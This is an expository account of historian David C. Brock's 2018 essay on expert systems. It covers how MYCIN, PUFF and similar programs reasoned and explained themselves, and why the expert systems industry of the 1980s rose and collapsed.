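# David C. Brock's essay on the history of expert systems and its lessons for AI

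## What Brock's essay argues and where it came from

In September 2018 the historian David C. Brock published an essay on expert systems, a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) program that researchers built and companies sold in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge that its builders drew from human specialists and wrote down explicitly, usually as if-then rules. Brock makes two claims in the abstract of *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018). The first is that much of the enthusiasm for machine learning, and of the commercial interest in it, had a forerunner in the experience of the expert systems community. In machine learning, a program works out its own behavior from large amounts of data. The second claim is that AI researchers have much to learn from how the expert systems community grappled with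 "intelligibility and instrumentality in the study of intelligence".

The essay is the opening article of *AI Magazine*, Vol. 39 No. 3 (2018). The magazine belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, so Brock was writing more for AI researchers than for fellow historians. The issue also covered the Alexa Prize and the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, which gives some idea of the commercial interest he had in mind. This account is based on the essay's abstract, the record of the panel behind it and related documents.

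Brock works at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. He joined at the start of 2016, as he told a meeting transcribed in Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), and became director of its center for software history, which collects, preserves and interprets that history. The museum's staff page, Computer History Museum's *David C. Brock*, also lists him as director of curatorial affairs and as coauthor of a biography of Gordon Moore and a documentary history of Fairchild Semiconductor. Much of his work is oral history, and when the museum launched the center, it credited him with over a hundred oral histories. The 2018 essay similarly grew out of a public conversation among four people who had helped to make the history it covers.

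### What an expert system is

The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, the text of an exhibit from 1985–86, describes an expert system as a program that offers advice on a subject much as a human expert might, using hundreds or thousands of rules that its builders worked out in conversation with experts. One of the exhibit's examples is a system that the Campbell Soup Company worked on with Texas Instruments to diagnose faults in the cookers that sterilize canned food. A typical rule in that system says roughly that if the temperature is off at a certain cooling spray, the air signals to and from its controller are correct, and the valve is not open, then the valve is not working properly.

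Rules like this one, together with facts about the field, make up the knowledge base, one of the two main parts of an expert system. The other is the inference engine, a general reasoning program that applies the knowledge base to a case and needs no built-in knowledge of soup. Campbell's engine worked backward from a possible conclusion, looking for rules and facts that would establish it. Other engines worked forward from the data to the conclusions that followed. The oil-services company Schlumberger used that method in a program that read measurements from boreholes and inferred the tilt and faulting of the rock.

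A program called PUFF shows that an expert system's rules could be replaced while its inference engine was kept. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) describes how his group at Stanford built PUFF with a San Francisco hospital to diagnose lung disease from breathing tests. The group already had MYCIN, an expert system for infectious diseases. They took out MYCIN's rules about infections, kept its inference engine, and put in 55 rules about lungs. One rule has four conditions: the patient's airway obstruction is at least mild, the lungs' ability to pass gas into the blood is at least mildly impaired, and two measures of lung volume exceed set thresholds. If all four hold, PUFF diagnoses emphysema with a strength of 0.9, on a scale where 1.0 means definite.

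The group used 100 cases to extract the rules and another 150 to test them. PUFF's diagnoses agreed with an expert's in roughly 90 to 100 percent of the test cases, depending on the disease and on how closely the group required the severity ratings to match. Agreement with an expert who read the same patient's test results does not show that either diagnosis was correct. Reaching that level of agreement took less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

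Those 55 rules weren't in any medical textbook. Someone had to get them from a lung specialist, and Feigenbaum called that person a knowledge engineer. According to Feigenbaum, this is difficult because an expert's knowledge consists mostly of good guesses and good practice, and the expert can't simply recite it, since "he knows more than he is aware of knowing." Knowledge engineering is therefore a repeated cycle in which the engineer takes the expert through many specific cases, writes down the rules that seem to guide the decisions, tests the program on new cases, and returns to the expert to correct its mistakes. The PUFF specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated to see wrong diagnoses follow logically from rules he had supplied. In 1968 the AI researcher Donald Michie called such work "epistemological engineering," which Feigenbaum shortened to "knowledge engineering"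 to make it easier to pronounce.

The method rested on Feigenbaum's claim that a program's power to solve problems comes primarily from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its inference engine. "Our agents must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor," he wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the historian Stephanie Dick (2019) treats this as a theory of intelligence and contrasts it with the approach that dominated after the mid-1950s, whose followers looked for the formal processes of human reasoning. She cites Brock's essay among her sources for the point that expert systems researchers thought intelligence depended on what experts know as well as how they think. If she is right, Brock's history of expert systems is also partly the history of an idea about minds.

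### The panel of February 2017

Brock moderated the panel at AAAI-17, the association's conference in San Francisco. *AI History* (2017), the page for the video recording, lists the four speakers and where they worked. Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford had started the line of research in 1965 with DENDRAL, a program for chemists. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), a colleague introduces him as the father of expert systems. Bruce Buchanan, by 2017 at the University of Pittsburgh, worked with Feigenbaum on DENDRAL and later coedited the standard book on MYCIN. Randall Davis of MIT worked on getting expertise into the machine and contributed the chapter "Interactive Transfer of Expertise" to the same book. AAAI lists the book's contents among its classics. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was the only one of the four who worked at a company.

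All of them had also been presidents of AAAI. They knew the work firsthand and had good reason to want the field to remember it.

The panel was prompted by the headline of a December 2016 article, *The Great A.I. Awakening*, in which Lewis-Kraus (2016) described in the New York Times Magazine how Google had rebuilt its translation service with machine learning, and how the same methods were about to reinvent computing. In the panel description, Computer History Museum's *AAAI-17 Invited Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) history*, the organizers treated the article as typical of the prevailing view, inside the field and outside it, that AI was waking up thanks to what they called "recognition systems", programs based on machine learning and neural networks that companies were putting to use. The organizers objected that there had been awakenings before. From roughly 1970 to 1993, they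 wrote, expert systems had captivated researchers and the public just as recognition systems did in 2017.

In 1985 Allen Newell, AAAI's first president, called expert systems "the major advance in the field during the last decade" and said their emergence had "transformed the enterprise of AI". Newell had made his name with the other approach, proposing with Herbert Simon that minds and computers are both symbol-processing systems, so he might have been expected to play down a movement that put knowledge ahead of general methods. His praise is good evidence of how highly AI researchers regarded expert systems in the mid-1980s, but much weaker evidence of how well the programs worked outside the laboratory.

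The organizers' other quotation is weaker. The trade paper Computerworld had reported that expert systems were putting society "at the brink of a massive application of artificial intelligence". The museum exhibit of 1985–86 counted several hundred expert systems in industrial use, for jobs from canning soup to planning space missions. Industry had begun to adopt them, but not on a massive scale. The quotation still shows what people were prepared to believe, which is what the panel needed it for, and it would fit in a 2016 article about machine learning.

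According to the organizers, the software industry absorbed expert systems technology, which is now "omnipresent but unnoted in contemporary software". Brock and Petrozzi (2020), in *CHM Releases New Recordings and Personal Stories with AI Expert Systems Pioneers*, later gave examples, including systems for maintenance and repair and for automated customer support. Neither the panel description nor the 2020 article measures how common such systems are, so "omnipresent" is best taken as the judgment of people who know the software well. It applies only to the technology and not to the companies that sold expert systems, most of which did not survive.

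### A parallel and a lesson

Brock's thesis has two parts, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The historical parallel is about the enthusiasm and commercial interest surrounding expert systems and machine learning. Old magazines, company records and participants' memories can all support it, and the panel's quotations provide some initial evidence. The parallel does not depend on the two technologies being alike, and Brock and Petrozzi call machine learning "very different from much of AI in the past". Feigenbaum described the difference at a museum meeting in 2018, saying that from a doctor "we wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust". The gold bar was the doctor's expertise and rules of good judgment in a single package. Machine learning instead works from large amounts of data, which are the gold dust in his comparison.

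Brock's lesson is about how researchers conduct themselves. One of his two key terms, intelligibility, is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its results. The expert systems researchers treated it as part of their job. Feigenbaum expected the knowledge engineer to make a program's inferences understandable to its user, and MYCIN could show its line of reasoning. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of the 1984 book that Buchanan edited with the physician and computer scientist Edward Shortliffe, defines an expert system as one that aims to provide expert-level solutions to complex problems, be understandable, and be flexible enough to take in new knowledge.

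Instrumentality is harder to interpret, because Brock's abstract doesn't define it. It most plausibly means a concern with what a system is useful for, as distinct from what it teaches about intelligence. This is an interpretation, but the expert systems literature supports it well. Feigenbaum wrote that he and his collaborators began in 1965 with "dual motives". They wanted to study how scientists form hypotheses, and they wanted programs that would one day be useful to working scientists. Other AI researchers were not sure that one project could serve both aims. Feigenbaum recalled that the standard response to DENDRAL in 1967 was to say that it sounded like good chemistry and ask what it had to do with AI.

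Two other historians were writing about the same tension at about the same time. In *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, Matthew Jones (2018) traces a culture in statistics and machine learning that valued accurate prediction over interpretable models. His clearest case is the statistician Leo Breiman, who found that combining many predictors cut the error rate dramatically but produced "an almost inscrutable prediction function". Breiman and those who followed him thought the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability. Dick describes the same change across AI, where researchers once wanted to reproduce human intelligence by human-like means and most now want systems that perform well by any means. She adds that a machine learning model can often predict that something is the case without providing an explanation.

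This partly explains Brock's word "instrumentality." Jones expressly leaves expert systems out of his article, and Dick does not cite Brock on usefulness or prediction. But together they show why a historian in 2018 might put intelligibility and instrumentality side by side. In Jones's story, people get useful predictions by giving up on understanding them, whereas Feigenbaum and Buchanan wanted both from the same program. Brock may instead have been thinking of programs as scientific instruments, built to find out how thinking works, a reading that the phrase "in the study of intelligence" leaves open. Feigenbaum's dual motives would fit that reading too, and both readings concern what an AI program is for.

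Brock's abstract does not predict that machine learning will collapse as the expert systems business did after its boom. Neither the abstract nor the panel description uses the phrase "AI winter", the usual name for a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after high expectations. The panel's organizers wrote that the excitement ended in 1993, but they immediately added that the technology survived quietly inside ordinary software. Someone could accept everything Brock says about intelligibility and instrumentality and still expect machine learning to keep succeeding.

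### Brock's later work on expert systems

In May 2018, a few months before the essay appeared, Brock and Burton Grad brought expert systems pioneers to Mountain View for a two-day meeting that covered the business side of the story. Grad was a veteran of General Electric and IBM who had cofounded the museum's software industry group. He told the pioneers that the companies interested him most, and he scheduled "the demise of the industry" for the second afternoon. He also said that a journal issue might come of the meeting if somebody felt motivated, but that he would not produce it himself.

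He and Brock edited a special issue of the IEEE Annals of the History of Computing, which came out as the first issue of 2022. Brock had announced it to fellow historians in a notice, *Expert Systems and the Commercialization of Artificial Intelligence*, as an issue with contributions from "key figures in various commercialization efforts". The contents list in dblp's *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing, Volume 44* (2022) includes Paul Harmon on how the expert systems business "grew and died", Douglas Lenat on his company Cycorp, and articles on Schlumberger and on the programming language Lisp. Harmon, Lenat and several other contributors had attended the 2018 meeting and were writing about companies and a trade they had worked in. *The business machine in biology* (Stevens, 2022), on the commercialization of AI in the life sciences, is one of the few articles in the issue by someone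 who had not been at that meeting.

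## How expert systems explained their answers, and what became of that aim

Expert systems are a good source of lessons about intelligibility because some of them could explain their answers step by step. This ability came from Feigenbaum's view that knowledge matters more than the method of inference. A builder who holds that view will write the knowledge as separate statements that an expert can read and correct, and will keep the reasoning program simple. The system can then use the same statements to explain its answers.

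In the passage Dick quotes, Feigenbaum offered his view as a hypothesis "from our experience to date", which began with DENDRAL. Chemists gave DENDRAL a mass spectrum, a record of the fragments a molecule breaks into, and the program worked out which molecular structures could have produced it. Its rules narrowed the candidates before it generated and tested them. The rules were all-or-nothing, and DENDRAL's builders nested them so that no two rules conflicted.

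Medicine turned out to be messier. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that when the Stanford group began collecting rules for MYCIN, their infectious disease experts kept using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected and edited that chapter and other project papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. The papers together describe MYCIN in enough detail for a reader to follow a diagnosis by hand.

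### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Suppose a laboratory has grown an unidentified bacterium from a patient's blood. MYCIN starts with the goal of identifying it and looks up every rule that could help. One is Rule 036, which van Melle gives in full in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. If the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is bacteroides.

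To use the rule, MYCIN needs three facts, and each one it lacks becomes a new goal with its own list of rules. MYCIN asks the doctor only when the rules can't supply a fact. If the doctor doesn't know, MYCIN drops the rule and tries another. Because of this backward reasoning, which Campbell's also used on its soup cookers, every question on the screen comes from a rule. MYCIN also checks each rule in advance for conditions already established as false. Once the bacterium has been identified as round, for example, MYCIN won't seek the oxygen result for Rule 036.

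Every fact and conclusion carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Doctors could enter their own doubts: in van Melle's sample consultation, the user answers a question about where the infection entered the body with "GI (6)", meaning the gut, but with some uncertainty. The arithmetic then has two steps:

- The certainty a rule gives its conclusion is the rule's strength multiplied by the certainty of its weakest premise.
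- If two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty is X + Y(1 − X).

This example uses real rules with invented certainties. Rule 050, which appears on a course page titled *MYCIN*, points to bacteroides, as Rule 036 does. It has a strength of 0.7 and three premises: the patient has a primary bloodstream infection, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut. If the doctor is sure of the first two premises and assigns the third a certainty of 0.8, the rule gives bacteroides 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Now suppose the stain and shape for Rule 036 are certain, but "anaerobic" has a certainty of only 0.5. That rule contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which closes 30 percent of the remaining 0.44 gap to certainty and raises the total to 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.44 = 0.692.

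The group kept revising this scheme. They added a cutoff of 0.2, below which MYCIN treated a premise as unknown, mainly to keep it from following weak evidence and asking the doctor too many questions. They also found that one contrary rule could cancel any number of supporting ones. Eight or nine rules might raise a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 would lower it to 0.199, just under the cutoff. Bill van Melle fixed this by dividing the sum of the positive and negative values by one minus the smaller of their absolute values, which keeps the hypothesis above 0.99 in the same example.

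The group knew that none of this was rigorous probability theory. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the numbers mattered by rounding the strength of every rule to a coarser scale and rerunning ten meningitis cases. With strengths rounded to multiples of 0.2, MYCIN chose the same drugs as before in every case. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 available, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the drugs changed in only three, partly because a single antibiotic often covers many organisms. The result fits Feigenbaum's view fairly well, since crude arithmetic did little harm to the advice. A fuller test would also have removed medical knowledge to see how much worse the program became.

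### "Why" and "how"

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. In response to WHY, it displays Rule 037 in English. MYCIN is trying to find the organism's category and has already established that the organism is a Gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria.

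If the doctor asks WHY a second time, MYCIN goes up one level to Rule 003, which uses the category to find the identity. The doctor can go down instead by asking HOW MYCIN reached a conclusion. For the oxygen question, it shows Rule 027 and its certainty of 0.8. For the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record, which the Stanford group called the history tree. Each entry in the tree was a goal, stored with the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each rule succeeded, and which condition failed if it didn't. MYCIN answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down it. It could also use the record to answer questions about conclusions it had not reached. In one of van Melle's examples, a user asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN finds a rule that would have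 concluded streptococcus and shows that the rule failed because it required a round organism and this one wasn't round.

Nobody had to write these explanations by hand. The rules used a library of about 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate a new rule as soon as someone added it. Once the developers of a rule-based program had done the work of extracting the knowledge, the explanations took almost no extra effort.

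Randall Davis used MYCIN's explanations to help repair its knowledge base. He built TEIRESIAS, a program that linked a medical expert to MYCIN. His *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) treats explanation as a prerequisite for adding knowledge, because an expert must first find out what the knowledge base already contains. In the worked example in *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft chapter by Davis, an expert notices that MYCIN has misidentified some organisms, uses the explanations to trace the source of the error, and then supplies a new rule.

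Working from a specific mistake made the rule easier to write. A rule meant to correct it has to apply to the case where it occurred, so all the rule's conditions must be true of that patient. TEIRESIAS could therefore check the expert's wording against the case. Van Melle reports that some experts also felt writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent.

### The blinded evaluation

The case for MYCIN also depends on how good its advice was, because a clear explanation doesn't make up for bad advice. An early evaluation on bloodstream infections had been encouraging but hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues hid the source of the advice from the judges in the next evaluation, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published in 1979.

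A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

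| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most experts accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
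| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. It seems to have prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on a narrow task, which was still remarkable in 1979. It also used fewer drugs than the hospital's doctors, who gave two or three in eight of the cases, though one or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

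The low scores all round also seem to reflect disagreement within the field. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin alone, as did four of the eight experts. The other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. When experts are this divided, a doctor has good reason to want to see the reasoning behind a recommendation. But the study didn't test MYCIN's explanations. The experts rated prescriptions without seeing any explanations, so the scores are evidence that a program can be both skilled and explainable, but not that the explanations helped anyone.

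### Explained cases and labeled cases

At the pioneers' meeting that the Computer History Museum recorded in May 2018, the veterans of expert systems compared their method with machine learning. Feigenbaum put the number of grains of gold dust that a builder now needs at 100,000. PUFF, he recalled, had about 400 rules and drew on some 215 cases. (That is far more than the 55 rules of 1977, so he was either thinking of a later version or misremembering.)

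Burt Grad, the moderator, remarked that 215 cases was a small sample. Peter Friedland, a founder of the expert systems company IntelliCorp, replied that he was missing the point. If the doctor had only labeled each case with a diagnosis, 215 would never have been enough. But the doctor had also explained each diagnosis, and an explanation can carry as much information as many labels. By contrast, the skin-disease program that Feigenbaum mentioned had learned only from photographs with labels such as "melanoma" or "eczema." Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at Schlumberger, added that his projects never had enough labeled examples to learn that way.

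So explanation was partly a way to get by with less data, and that reason for wanting it weakened once data became easy to get. Denny Brown, formerly of the expert systems company Teknowledge, described people who sort day-old chicks by sex but can't say what they are looking for. They train a beginner by having him guess and telling him whether he was right, until he can do it too, and he can't explain it either. Brown thought machine learning worked the same way. He granted that it has economic value whether or not anyone understands it, but said it was less interesting to people who want to write systems that explain themselves.

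His example also shows a limit of knowledge engineering, which has little to offer when the expert has no reasons to give. Much human skill may be more like chick-sexing than reading lung tests. Paul Harmon raised another problem at the same meeting. DeepMind's Go program had played moves that human masters had considered and rejected, and a leading player had since adopted some of them. Interviewing masters would not have produced those moves. People can evidently learn from a system that gives no reasons, if the results are good enough and available to study.

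### Who used the explanations?

Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanations as a student, says expert systems projects in the 1970s treated explanation as "an obvious design requirement". In a talk to human factors specialists, Clancey (2019) recalled that the MYCIN team used the explanation system every day to refine its models. He complained that iPhone Maps and Netflix were primitive by comparison because neither could answer a simple question about its recommendations.

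The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich remembers the commercial side differently. In *Issues Concerning AI Transparency* (2016), he describes an "explanation paradox" in which buyers in the 1980s insisted that an expert system have an explanation facility, but "no one ever used these in practice". He suggests that people come to trust a system after surprisingly little experience with it, perhaps because they overestimate how general its knowledge is.

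Neither man offers usage figures. Clancey is recalling his own project after four decades, and Dietterich's claim is a line on a slide. But they can easily both be right, because they are talking about different people. Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, point out that developers want a trace of what the program did so they can debug it, while end users want a rationale that gives them reason to trust it. MYCIN's trace was excellent for debugging, but a busy customer whose system usually gave sensible answers had less reason to read it. Clancey partly concedes this when he says that consumers might not care about explanations, although programmers need them.

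If this is right, the history of expert systems supports a narrower lesson than the usual one. Intelligibility helped the people who had to find and fix mistakes, but there is much less evidence that it changed what ordinary users did. Dietterich's account is a reason not to treat demand for a feature as proof that people use it.

### A trace is not a justification

MYCIN's explanations gave users only part of what a doctor could have told them. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed a fact and the goal that the rule served. It could not explain why anyone should believe the rule. Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had pointed this out in 1976.

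The rules did not include the reasons behind them. One rule recommended treating a burn patient for the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can infect burns. The experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. But the rule contained only a single number, which combined how likely the infection was with how harmful it would be to miss it. A doctor who disagreed with that number would not have found the experts' reasons for it in the trace.

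Some of the group worried that the numbers would make the rules unreadable. In 1976 the physician Victor Yu was writing meningitis rules with strengths of 0.05 or 0.1, too weak to count alone but meant to add up. Clancey objected by e-mail that each rule should make sense on its own, and that he didn't see how a piece of evidence could leave a fact unknown. He suspected that Yu's small rules were fragments of larger ones. Yu replied that his premises were independent of each other. Yu's system later won the blinded evaluation, so the rules Clancey found hardest to interpret evidently worked.

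Clancey later described the general problem in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. MYCIN's rules were compiled from underlying models of disease, and only those models could justify them. The experts knew the models but had left them out, along with their reasons for considering questions in a certain order. Clancey then built NEOMYCIN, which represented diagnostic strategy explicitly and separately from the medical facts. This made better explanations possible, but the builders had to get even more knowledge from experts.

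A well-tested AI system could earn trust without explaining its answers. Preece and colleagues observe that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because there is solid evidence that they do, but caution that a proven treatment can fail in new circumstances. Clancey doubts that explanation is enough. He said in 2019 that adding an explanation module to the Boeing 737 Max would not have prevented its crashes, which he blamed on how companies design and certify automated systems around people.

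MYCIN's trace was, however, directly connected to the mechanism that produced its answers. Dietterich asks how to ensure that an explanation is faithful to that mechanism, and one of his tests is whether a user can edit the explanation and get the right change in the system's behavior. Expert systems met that test almost automatically, because the program ran the same rules that the expert read. A present-day language model can write fluent reasons for its answers, but those reasons are more output from the same network, and correcting them does not correct whatever in the network produced them.

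## Why the expert systems business rose and fell

Companies' best evidence that expert systems could save money was XCON, a program that turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment's VAX computers into configurations the factory could build. The historian Thomas Haigh tells its story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed XCON, and its first release had 480 rules. Almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems explained that XCON had cut months from delivery times by removing a long review and testing process. Digital claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

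Governments added to the excitement. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state program that included work on computers people could address in ordinary language, alarmed Americans. Feigenbaum encouraged this fear, warning that Japan would overtake the US in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless Washington spent heavily on expert systems. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications and choosing self-driving vehicles as a test case.

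Private money followed, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone, though he gives no source. Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp told the Computer History Museum that almost 10,000 people came to that year's international AI conference in Los Angeles, about 8,500 of them for the trade show. Many exhibitors were selling shells, which are expert systems with the knowledge removed so that customers can add rules for another field.

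The table covers five of the best-known start-ups. The revenue figures are mostly what their founders and early employees remembered at the Computer History Museum meeting in May 2018.

| Company | What it mainly sold | Yearly revenue at its height | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Training, shells, custom systems | About $25 million | Merged with American Cimflex in 1989 |
| IntelliCorp | The shell KEE, then services | About $20 million | Sold its assets in 2019 |
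| Inference | The shell ART, then customer-support software | $20–30 million | Bought around 2000 |
| Carnegie Group | Custom projects and tools | Over $30 million | Sold in 1998 for about $15 million |
| Syntelligence | Finished systems for banks and insurers | $10–20 million | Closed in early 1991 |

The business was small even before it fell. The best years of the first four add up to roughly $100 million, and those years didn't all coincide.

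Much of the early software ran on Lisp machines, workstations designed for the Lisp programming language that cost about $100,000 each. Programmers loved them, and Doug Lenat, who led the Cyc project to write down common-sense knowledge, said his team gave them up only when PCs were about 50,000 times faster. Buyers were less impressed. Herb Schorr, who ran IBM's push into AI, asked Texas Instruments for figures showing that its Lisp machine outperformed an ordinary Sun workstation, but never got any. He also had a building full of Cobol programmers and nobody who knew Lisp. Makers of general-purpose workstations had far more customers to pay for new chips, and their machines soon outperformed Lisp machines.

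### The warning of 1984

Some researchers saw trouble coming while money was still pouring in. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion from the AI association's 1984 conference. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with a worst case set five years in the future. (XCON's designer, also on the panel, was a different McDermott.) In this scenario, Strategic Computing collapses when its vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation makes no progress, every start-up fails, and large companies lose interest. Researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", but he didn't think it, or even a milder version, was very likely.

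His colleague Roger Schank was gloomier and more specific. He said large companies were all setting up AI groups, but there weren't enough trained people, so they were filling the groups with staff who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that these groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that the company presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

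Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described". That's mostly right. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its computing money toward numerical supercomputing. But Schlumberger kept using AI in its oilfield services, though McDermott had named it among the companies that would lose interest, and several of the start-ups struggled on through the 1990s.

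### Asking the founders

One session of the May 2018 meeting was about why expert systems declined. According to the Computer History Museum's transcript, Burt Grad, who moderated it with Brock, bluntly told the founders that their industry had not grown, whereas the database and desktop publishing industries had grown even though individual companies failed.

Their answers need to be read with some care, because most of the people in the room had started or worked for the companies they were discussing, and they were recalling events from about thirty years before. On the first day, Friedland and Feigenbaum agreed that IntelliCorp, which both had helped to start, went out of business in about 2001 or 2002. On the second day, according to another Computer History Museum transcript, Friedland looked the company up on the web and found that it was still in business.

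### Knowledge cost too much

Feigenbaum answered Grad with a story from 1987, when he asked the president of Fujitsu Laboratories, a great enthusiast for AI, what message to take home to Americans about expert systems. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

Expert systems remained expensive after their rules were written. Feigenbaum put the cost of maintaining XCON, which had to be updated as Digital changed its products, at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. By 1989, according to Haigh, Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Other companies also had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to automate expertise, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Lenat also worried that as a knowledge base grew, it would become harder to keep consistent, so each new rule could take longer to add than the one before.

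Digital's figures can also support the conclusion that XCON's upkeep was well worth its cost. If they are roughly right, maintaining XCON cost about 7 percent of what it and its sister system saved. Upkeep would have been a serious problem only for companies with much less to gain, as most companies probably had.

Knowledge wasn't always hard to get, either. Peter Hart, a founder of Syntelligence, told the Computer History Museum that interviewing loan and insurance specialists "worked great", and that once a system was basically built, the customers' best experts could refine the rules without an intermediary. Feigenbaum described how Ed Mahler, a manager at DuPont, bought the cheapest PC software he could find and taught the company's chemists to be their own knowledge engineers. These were unusually capable people working on problems they knew well, but their experience shows that the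 bottleneck wasn't inevitable.

Grad said that programming is also very difficult, but the software industry learned to manage it by developing better methods. Lenat thought the expert systems companies had skipped that step. He said they should have used their technology on themselves first and built more programs like Randall Davis's TEIRESIAS to help people write and debug rules.

### The companies sold empty tools

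"We were selling reasoning, not answers," Feigenbaum said of the shells. This was hard for him to say, because he had argued since the 1970s that a program's power comes from its knowledge. If he was right, the shells lacked the valuable part of an expert system, since they came without that knowledge.

Expert system shells were easy to copy. Feigenbaum complained that Teknowledge spent a million dollars developing its own shell when it could have licensed one from Stanford. Teknowledge charged around $20,000 for its shell, and then a Berkeley company brought out a PC program that, by his account, did the same thing for $99. Neuron Data, another start-up, sold a shell with a graphical interface for the Macintosh at about $2,500. NASA stopped paying Inference for ART, wrote its own version of the inference engine and released it as open source.

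Lenat complained that the tools were too complicated. He loved ART, but he said that customers generally began by turning off its advanced features because they didn't understand them. This is compatible with the tools being trivial to copy, because if customers used only the simplest part of an expensive tool, a cheap program that did that part was enough to compete with it.

Brad Allen, who helped build ART, explained why the companies were slow to notice. Within a few months of its launch in 1984, Inference was selling about $1 million worth of software a month, some of it to federal agencies responding to the Fifth Generation scare. Allen said federal money gave the companies an "extremely skewed image" of their market. The early buyers were experimenting, and once they finished, they decided the tools were too expensive or that they could do the work in-house.

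Feigenbaum ran into the same problem at Shell. IntelliCorp had a customer in the research group, but Feigenbaum also tried to sell to the department that ran Shell's main computers. The manager there told him how hard it had been to get anything new onto those machines, and thought he was crazy to suggest Lisp.

Inference's later history supports this explanation. The company moved into software for customer-support staff, which had a specific use and an obvious buyer, and by Allen's account it was earning $20–30 million a year in the mid-1990s. Senator also thinks customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their field, since acquiring that knowledge was the major cost.

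Syntelligence sold finished systems for judging the risk of commercial loans and insurance policies, rather than a shell. Initial license fees ran from $1 million to $3 million, and by the late 1980s the company was profitable, with thousands of users in four countries. (Hart recalled that the users' bosses occasionally consulted the systems' explanations, a small exception to Tom Dietterich's claim that nobody did.) In January 1990 the company had enough cash to last a year without a sale, but a recession hit banks and insurers, and it sold nothing for a year. Hart closed it in early 1991. He blamed the recession and said that hype and AI winters had nothing to do with it.

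### There were never enough customers

Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter on the industry for ten years, thought there was never enough of a market for the large systems the companies wanted to build. He didn't think better products would have saved the business.

Harmon's best argument is that sales also faded at about the same time for firms selling shells for PCs or IBM mainframes, even though these firms hadn't come out of universities and their customers didn't need to buy a Lisp machine. This makes it hard to blame the collapse on professors who couldn't run a business, or on expensive hardware. He added that thirty years later, companies still weren't asking for expert systems. A few needed one, but many more needed something simpler.

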